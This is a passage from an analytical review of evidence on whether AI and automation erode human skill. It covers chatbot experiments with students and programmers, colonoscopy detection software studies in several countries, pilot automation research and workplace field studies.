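The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. On those three, people who had had access to the AI did worse and skipped more questions. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

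Skipped problems counted as wrong answers, so the lower scores partly reflect reduced effort. On the problems they attempted, people who had been given AI got 79% right in the second experiment, compared with 83% for the others. In the reading experiment, the figures were 83% and 90%. The AI group therefore did somewhat worse even on problems they didn't skip, though they may have tried less hard on those too. Participants also lost nothing by giving up, whereas a student in an exam has a reason to continue.

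Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why participants became less persistent, though the experiments tested neither. People who have watched a machine finish a task in seconds may find their own pace unbearably slow, and people who haven't struggled with a problem may not know that they can solve it. Some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose a machine that could give them every answer, which is a bigger loss than losing a sidebar of worked examples.

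It seems more likely that the people without AI refreshed a rusty skill during practice than that a quarter of an hour with a chatbot erased the fractions the others had learned at school. The experiment can't show which happened, because the pretest problems were easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would last until the next day.

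### Learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers on Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' programming experience, but none had used Trio, so they had no earlier skill with it to lose. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, including a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

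The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who did not (p = 0.010). That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This makes sense because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with only one error for the typical programmer with AI.

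The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time, so the time limit may have hidden part of the AI's advantage.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

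| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
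| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows scored about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and again people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions about concepts may already have understood more about programs of this kind.

Shen did the research in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has an interest in how people understand the results. The main finding does little to promote these products, but the idea that careful users still learn suits a company that sells them. In its summary of the study, Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns of use don't establish cause and effect, and that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict how a programmer's skills develop.

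The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects mainly to the result about time. Half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and he calculates that without these people, AI users were about 25% faster. His figure has a weakness similar to the one in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. It excludes people because of what they did after random assignment, and nobody can identify the matching people in the other group. Still, Goedecke is right that the study is poor evidence that AI saves no time for programmers who paste its code.

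He also wonders why the researchers chose GPT-4o, which was already old. A newer system might have saved more time, but people might also have learned less. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need less from the programmer than a chat assistant does, to have a larger effect on learning.

Goedecke argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much overall. If a programmer with AI learns 75% as much per task but completes a third more tasks in the same time, she learns the same amount in total. This assumes that what she learns adds up across tasks. If she never fixes an error herself, she may not learn how even after a hundred tasks. Goedecke says he doesn't know whether doing more tasks makes up for learning less from each, and he accepts that people who hand over a whole task learn much less from it. He suggests that programmers may one day have to set aside time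 to study their code, much as doctors take courses.

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. This kind of cheating could distort any online experiment that relies on asking people not to use AI, including Liu and colleagues'.

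### A plain chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

Unlike the studies of fractions and programming, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI. The trial involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students practised mathematics that their teachers had already covered, and could use their notes and textbook. They then took an exam without any help.

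One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and avoid giving solutions, written with help from teachers. The rest had no AI.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No clear difference |

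These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If those students had averaged 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, for example, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44 in the practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30.

The chat records suggest that this happened because students often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it, whereas they asked GPT Tutor for help or tried an answer themselves first. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports that students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

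This trial assigned students to the tutor at random, so it is much better evidence that the design of an aid matters than a comparison of people who chose to ask for hints with people who chose to ask for answers. It can't show which of the tutor's features made the difference, because the two versions differed in several ways. The tutor only prevented the harm. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it but did no better in the exam than classmates who had worked from a textbook, so a school that judged the tutor by practice scores would greatly overrate it.

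The trial compared students with their classmates, not with their own earlier results, so it can show that some students learned less than others but not that they lost something they once knew. Exam marks alone also do not show how hard students tried.

### When practice with AI improved unaided results

In some trials, people who learned with AI did better on later unaided tests than people who learned without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT with no special safeguards, while others could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. On a test without any aids, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher. Their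 lead was about the same a week later (0.27 standard deviations).

These students used AI differently from those in the Turkish trial, where a plain chatbot did harm, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. When Contractor and Reyes asked students with access how they had used AI, 44% said to explain difficult concepts and only 16% said to draft text. Students with access also spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. A mathematics student who copies a solution skips the practice needed for the exam, but a student who asks for an explanation of carbon capture still has to read it, and the test was about what she had read.

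The result may be somewhat too favourable to AI. Contractor and Reyes report that students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the test, which could have raised their scores. Low effort is less of a concern here than in the fraction experiments, because each correct answer earned students a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes.

Hints written by AI can also help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people learning algebra or statistics to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned more than those with none, but not significantly more than those with human tutors' hints. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer ChatGPT's hints, except that they are much cheaper to produce.

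In medical education, the gains are clearer while students have the AI than afterwards. In the pilot trial *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students who prepared with a chatbot made for their course scored 14.9 out of 16 in group discussions, compared with 13.7 after ordinary preparation. On a later test of what they remembered, they scored 1.7 out of 2 against 1.5, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but a two-point test is too crude to show whether the chatbot helped them remember more. *Integrating ChatGPT in Orthopedic Education for Medical Undergraduates* reports a trial with exams at the end of the semester. Students who had used ChatGPT had a higher average total, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31). They did significantly better in surgery and in obstetrics and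 gynaecology, but not in internal medicine, paediatrics or infectious diseases. Testing five subjects separately makes it more likely that one of them will show a difference by chance.

### Weeks, months and years later

Most of these experiments ended within an hour or two. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which André Barcaui found a lasting drop in performance among undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found a gain that lasted a week, so results from the longer trials with students are no more consistent than those from the short ones.

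Chess players train with computers but may not use them in tournaments, so chess offers a much longer record of how people perform without the aid. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the benefit going to weaker players. However, a chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves players to think of their own moves, whereas an AI that writes code can also take over the user's thinking.

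Yao looked for such effects among 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less in the site's contests, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of their average gain, for each standard deviation increase in those signs. Among those who reached a major student contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards this style of practice was associated with, if anything, higher team scores. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to practise better and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because nobody assigned these programmers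 to use AI and some of the signs may have other causes.

Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. Yao reports that when an AI assistant at a call centre broke down, employees who had been using it still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, though they had also gained ordinary experience in the meantime. Shen and Tamkin mention a less hopeful case, in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost the ability when it was taken away, leaving them no more or less skilled than when they started.

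In the longest randomised experiment Yao describes, which lasted three months, David Autor and colleagues found that AI improved practising patent lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers, who had the most skill to lose, did better than colleagues who had never been given AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which Autor and colleagues take to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Studies of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI have raised more concern about deskilling, but those studies did not assign the doctors at random.

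## Measurements of skill in doctors and pilots who use automation

The experiments with students and programmers mostly show what people fail to learn when a machine does their practice for them. Researchers have also measured doctors at work and airline pilots in simulators to find out whether experienced professionals lose a skill they already have.

Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the wall. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. This rate is easy to count, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box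 around anything that resembles a growth. A clinic can switch the software off, so researchers can count what the doctor finds without it.

### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced such software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies done in about the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

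Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it. Allowing for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. The 95% interval for this odds ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.53 to 0.89.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy against 0.062). They found six cancers before and eight afterwards. There were too few cases to rule out a loss of skill, but the results don't suggest that the doctors had begun to miss the worst growths.

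The fall was uneven. The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The clinics that started with the highest rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why some fell further than others, but not the overall fall, because nobody selected the clinics for having high starting rates.

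A change in the patients might explain it. On 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for both, but they only divided ages into under 60 and 60 or over. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. Sánchez adds that detection may vary with the season. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

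With the software running, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), which is also below the 28.4% they found before anyone had AI. If the patients had been comparable and the software had raised detection as it usually does, the rate should have been above 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without the software.

Another possible explanation is that the doctors had become less watchful and the software only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude from it that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. In those trials, the doctors who worked without AI for comparison had often been using it with other patients, which could have made them worse.

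### Three phases in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how well doctors performed without AI after having used it. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

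The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) and judged it to be 5 millimetres or larger. They didn't count adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84) and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Once it was gone, neither group did clearly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

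The less experienced doctors' 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the colonoscopies, rather than a lasting gain. The three of the seven with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If every doctor had exactly repeated their first rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for this and gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

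Pedersen and colleagues also looked at each doctor separately. Three of the experienced doctors had improved and three had got worse. These results are weak evidence about any one doctor, because with 100 colonoscopies in a phase, chance alone can change a doctor's rate by ten points.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The intervals for experienced doctors, 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 in Norway, overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who started at 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall of about five points, to about 23%, and an odds ratio of 0.89 would mean a fall of little more than two points. A true fall of somewhere between two and five points would therefore fit both studies. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a small improvement, but it counts against a fall as large as the Polish estimate.

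Overlapping intervals don't prove that two studies agree, so it is better to test the difference directly. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time. The two results are therefore not far enough apart to establish that the evidence on deskilling is inconsistent, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, describes it that way and may turn out to be right. Pedersen and colleagues observed no deskilling in Norway, but their trial could have missed a modest amount.

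If the results do differ, there are several possible reasons.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers got the data | From past records | From a trial planned in advance |
| Unaided work they measured | AI-off days, with AI still in use on other days | Colonoscopies after the clinics had removed AI |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp judged to be at least 5 mm |
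| Software | Olympus ENDO-AID | Medtronic GI Genius |
| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included (13%) |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasize timing most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad effect may have worn off. If that is right, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so they can't have lost skill from lack of practice in three months. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when software was marking the polyps. That experiment measured people while they were using the software, so it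 shows how such a habit might start, but not that the habit persists when the software is off.

The studies also differed in what they counted, which may matter as much. If the Polish doctors had begun to overlook only the smallest adenomas, counting from 5 millimetres, as in Norway, would not have shown the change. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which fits this explanation because small adenomas are rarely advanced.

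The experienced Norwegians may also have been at little risk of losing skill, because the software never improved their results. Doctors who ignore an aid are unlikely to come to depend on it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such software. Most of those late in their careers had chosen to stop using it because its false alarms distracted them, while those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Thirteen interviews are weak evidence, but they suggest that studies of deskilling should record how much each doctor relies on the aid.

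Other differences seem less important. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of several companies' products that found only minor differences in how well they performed. Doctors in the Norwegian trial knew that researchers were counting what they found, so they may have looked harder. In Poland, the researchers collected the data after the colonoscopies were over.

### The letters, and three years in Japan

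In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who can count on software to spot growths may spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off. They recommend that hospitals record results with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulator practice with it switched off.

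The Polish data don't support the idea that the doctors moved their effort elsewhere, though the idea is reasonable. If they had, something else should have improved, and nothing the researchers measured clearly did. But the researchers had no data on how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel wall, so they could have missed an improvement there.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see than ordinary adenomas and can also become cancerous. The Polish study did not count them. If doctors who use AI learn to wait for a box on the screen, they may miss growths that the software is bad at marking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the loss might be larger for these growths. They also described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

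Some evidence goes against a loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it, and kept running totals that rose when doctors found adenomas more often than expected. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the rest showed no significant change.

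This result counts against the idea that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI part of the time, since the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without it throughout. But all the Japanese doctors had access to AI, so the study can't show how much they would have improved over the three years without it. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the findings but notes that the team included developers of the software. The editorial wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

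Two readers, Henry and East, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers in patients examined without AI (31, against 16 with it). In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the patients that their matching had not removed. The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. But if the matching left such differences between patients, they could also have kept the unaided detection rate up. The reply also cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which found that using AI during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Like the Polish study, this one used existing records.

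### Airline pilots

Researchers have worried about loss of skill in pilots for longer than in doctors. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots, who flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure which navigation step to take next, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had stopped working.

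Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds had wandered while the automation was flying. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally involved in supervising the machine. The causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who navigates well may find it easier to follow what the automation is doing. The pilots flew better than they navigated, but the study can't show how much skill they had lost because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers.

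In "Flying the Needles" (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots hand-fly an approach to a runway in a simulator. A radio beam marked the correct path, and two needles showed how far the aircraft was to the side of the beam and above or below it. The pilots had to keep both needles centred without computed steering guidance. Half of them flew short-haul routes and half long-haul, with captains and first officers in each group. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beam. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school did.

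This study is good evidence that manual precision depends on recent practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite it in their reply as a case of excessive automation reducing pilots' manual skills, which is also the claim in its subtitle, but it is only indirect evidence for that. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft and differed mainly in how often they flew an approach, because a short-haul pilot may land several times in a day and a long-haul pilot only a few times in a month. Automation matters here to the extent that it takes practice away. Pilots were also not assigned to fleets at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had reported a related finding in 2010, that airline pilots' very recent flying experience was linked to how they handled the controls.

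Casner's pilots flew well by hand, while Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots flew less precisely than their colleagues. These findings are compatible because a pilot can lose some precision and still land safely. The two studies suggest different kinds of practice for airlines. Regular hand-flying should keep pilots precise, but it gives them no practice in keeping track of their position if the map is still on.

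Pilots in a simulator also know that something is likely to go wrong. In 2013 Casner and colleagues presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies, including a stall, either as in their regular training or unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but less appropriately and less consistently when the same emergency surprised them. The crew of Air France 447 were also taken by surprise. Good scores in an announced test may therefore overstate how well a pilot would handle an emergency on an ordinary flight.

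### What before-and-after comparisons can establish

In the Polish study, unaided detection was lower after AI arrived than before. To show that AI caused the fall, researchers would also need to know what would have happened without it. They usually estimate this by following similar clinics that don't get AI over the same months. If such clinics had existed in Poland and their detection rate had fallen by 4 points when screening stopped, only 2 points of the 6-point fall could be due to AI.

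The Norwegian design is stronger in one respect, because the researchers first introduced the software and then removed it. The less experienced doctors' results rose when AI arrived and returned to about their starting level when it left, and few other causes would come and go on the same dates. However, the trial has the same weakness as the Polish study for measuring lasting effects on skill. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors were on average about two years into the trial, and one might have expected them to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, ending where they began is a sign of never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that time alone may change a doctor's skill. They also cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. If the same was true of these doctors, there may have been little improvement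 for AI to prevent.

The American health service for veterans has come closest to making the missing comparison. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study in which the service gave AI to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies doctors had done with the software on, so they couldn't measure unaided skill, and they describe the effect on it as undetermined. The data from the Polish clinics included unaided colonoscopies, but there were no clinics without AI to compare them with. A study that gave AI to some clinics at random and then switched it off there on random days could separate a loss of skill from a change in the patients. Such a study would be harder to run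 in the veterans' service now, because the service has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

### Setting the loss against the gain

At the veterans' facilities that received AI, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At the others it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%, so AI added about 4.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials showed a false gain because doctors had got worse from using AI. That can't explain the gain here, because the comparison facilities had not received the software. All groups of doctors gained by similar amounts, including those who had started above 65%, although Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected AI to help mainly those with low detection rates.

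Not every study finds a gain. Zhou reports that the detection rate across 44 randomised trials was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, but that her own hospital, Stanford, tried the software for three months, saw no benefit and stopped using it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at centres that already detected many adenomas. The rate was somewhat higher with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

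A clinic's overall gain or loss from AI depends on how often the software is on. If AI adds *g* points when it is on, subtracts *l* points when it is off, and is on for a share *p* of colonoscopies, the overall change is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. The clinic gains if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*).

| Gain with AI on | Loss with AI off | Share of colonoscopies needing AI to break even |
|---|---|---|
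| 4.9 points (veterans' study) | 6.0 points (Poland) | 55% |
| 4.9 points (veterans' study) | 1.5 points (Norway's best estimate for experienced doctors) | 23% |
| 2.0 points (pooled trials, if 6 of their 8 points came from doctors who had got worse) | 6.0 points (Poland) | 75% |

These combinations mix countries with very different patients, so they are only a guide. They suggest that a clinic that nearly always uses AI would find more adenomas overall, even if the whole Polish fall was real and due to AI. With the figures in the first row, a clinic that had AI on for 95% of colonoscopies would gain about 4.4 points. The Polish clinics themselves, however, found fewer adenomas than before even on days when AI was on, so if AI caused the fall, they would have found fewer however often they used it.

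An average also hides who loses out. Patients examined with the software on benefit, but patients are worse off if they come in on a day it fails or if their doctor has moved to a clinic without it.

Adenoma counts are also only an indirect measure of cancer risk. Many of the extra growths found with AI are very small, and few of those would ever have become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors who use AI also remove 11 to 39% more harmless tissue. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths. It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors' loss of skill would lead to more cancers, because they found as many advanced adenomas after AI arrived as before.

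Switching the software off for practice, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, would also put some patients at risk of a missed adenoma. If the veterans' figures hold elsewhere, in about five of every 100 colonoscopies done without AI, the doctor would find no adenoma when the software would have helped to find one. A clinic could avoid most of that risk by having doctors practise on recorded videos, but they wouldn't get practice at steering the camera.

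## What workers do and say: field observation and surveys

Detection rates show how many adenomas a doctor found, but not what she was doing when she missed one. To learn that, researchers have to watch people at work, often for months, and ask them about it. They may see workers form a habit or stop making a check before error counts change. But they can follow only a few workplaces this closely, and seldom have a similar workplace without the machine for comparison. Surveys reach far more people but record only what those people believe about their work.

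### From the senses to the screen

Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, spent several years in the early 1980s observing and interviewing people in eight organisations for her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Three of the sites were American pulp and paper mills at different stages of moving to computer control. Before the change, operators judged the process with their senses. They could tell how well a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of its fire, and they could tell the state of the pulp by handling it. After the change, they sat in a control room and read numbers on a screen.

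Zuboff called the old ability action-centred skill, which people learn by doing the work and often can't put into words. The new job required intellective skill, her term for the ability to work out from symbols what is happening somewhere else. An operator who sees a low temperature on the screen has to ask whether the process has cooled or the sensor has failed, and which other readings would differ in each case. The mill workers' jobs lost one kind of skill and began to demand another. Braverman's account of managers taking the thinking out of work does not describe this change well.

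Whether operators got to use the new skill depended partly on their managers. A computer that controls a process also produces a continuous record of it, and Zuboff coined the word "informating" for this. A manager interested only in automating will use the computer to run the mill with fewer and less skilled people, while another might give operators the record so they can understand and improve the process. At one mill, operators who could see the running costs of a paper machine found ways to reduce them, and some managers worried about what would be left for managers to do.

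Many of the operators Zuboff studied had learned the work by hand, so when they read a number on the screen they could picture what was happening in the boiler. Her fieldwork couldn't show how well the operators Bainbridge worried about would manage, because they would have started at the screen.

### Tasks that are hard to divide

The Fitts list and the later model of four functions both assume that a designer can divide a task into parts and assign them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave a reason to doubt this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She studied a large photocopier with a built-in program meant to guide users through complicated jobs. In sessions of an hour or two, she filmed people using it for the first time, some of them in pairs so that they would talk to each other.

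The program contained a plan for each job and used a few signals, such as a pressed button or an open cover, to infer how far the user had got. It could not detect anything else users did or said. Suppose two people copy one page and the display then repeats the instruction to place the document on the glass. This could mean that they should copy the next page, or that the first attempt failed and they should repeat it. A colleague standing beside them would notice that they were puzzled, but the program registered only that nobody had pressed the button.

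Suchman concluded that people treat a plan as a rough guide and decide what to do next from what they find in front of them. A machine that has only the plan therefore misses much of the task. A few hours of film of beginners can't show how often misunderstandings between user and machine occur, and practised users surely have fewer. Still, the films show why a machine may fail to ask for or offer help when its user needs it most.

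Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had watched airline crews from the cockpit, found a similar difficulty in work that was going well. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) describes a routine descent in an MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows, the pilots have to extend the wing flaps in stages, and the lowest safe speed at each stage depends on the aircraft's weight. One pilot works out the weight and places the card for it, taken from a booklet, where both can see it. They then set movable markers around the rim of each airspeed dial. Neither pilot then has to recall a number, because each can see whether the needle is approaching the next marker.

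Memory of the speeds is spread across both pilots, the card and the markers. If a designer gave the job of remembering to a computer, the crew would lose some arithmetic, but also the moment when two people look at the same speeds and may notice that one of them has picked the wrong card. Dekker and Woods had this kind of side effect in mind when they objected to moving one function at a time. Hutchins doesn't count how often the crew's cross-checks catch a mistake, so his paper can't settle whether a computer would do better. It does suggest that designers should find out what a routine accomplishes before replacing part of it.

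### Surgical trainees and the robot

A machine can also reduce trainees' practice without doing their work for them. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane spent two years observing surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others. He writes in The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* that he watched hundreds of operations, some traditional and some robotic.

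In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs help from a resident (a doctor training in a speciality), who starts by holding tissue out of the way and takes on harder parts of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control several instruments from a console, though it is hardly automation in the usual sense, because it doesn't decide or cut anything on its own. The surgeon no longer needs the resident's help, and letting her take the controls slows the operation down, so she spends most of it watching. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

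A small minority of residents became competent anyway. In a talk transcribed on Amara, Beane says they did this by bending and breaking rules. They began working on robotic surgery in medical school, to the detriment of their general education. They spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings of operations, although residents were supposed to learn in the operating theatre. They also found chances to operate on patients with little expert supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning".

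Beane could see that the hospitals' training wasn't working because he watched the residents who didn't learn as well as those who did, and could compare their training with traditional surgery at the same hospitals. A hospital that looked only at the successful residents might miss the problem. His study is good evidence of never-skilling and how it comes about. It doesn't show how much worse the other residents' patients fared, which would require following those residents' results after training. Hospitals couldn't adopt shadow learning as it stands, because part of it consists of letting beginners struggle on patients without enough supervision. They could more easily copy the simulator hours. They could also reserve part of each suitable operation for the resident and accept that it will take longer.

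### Radiologists who disagree with the software

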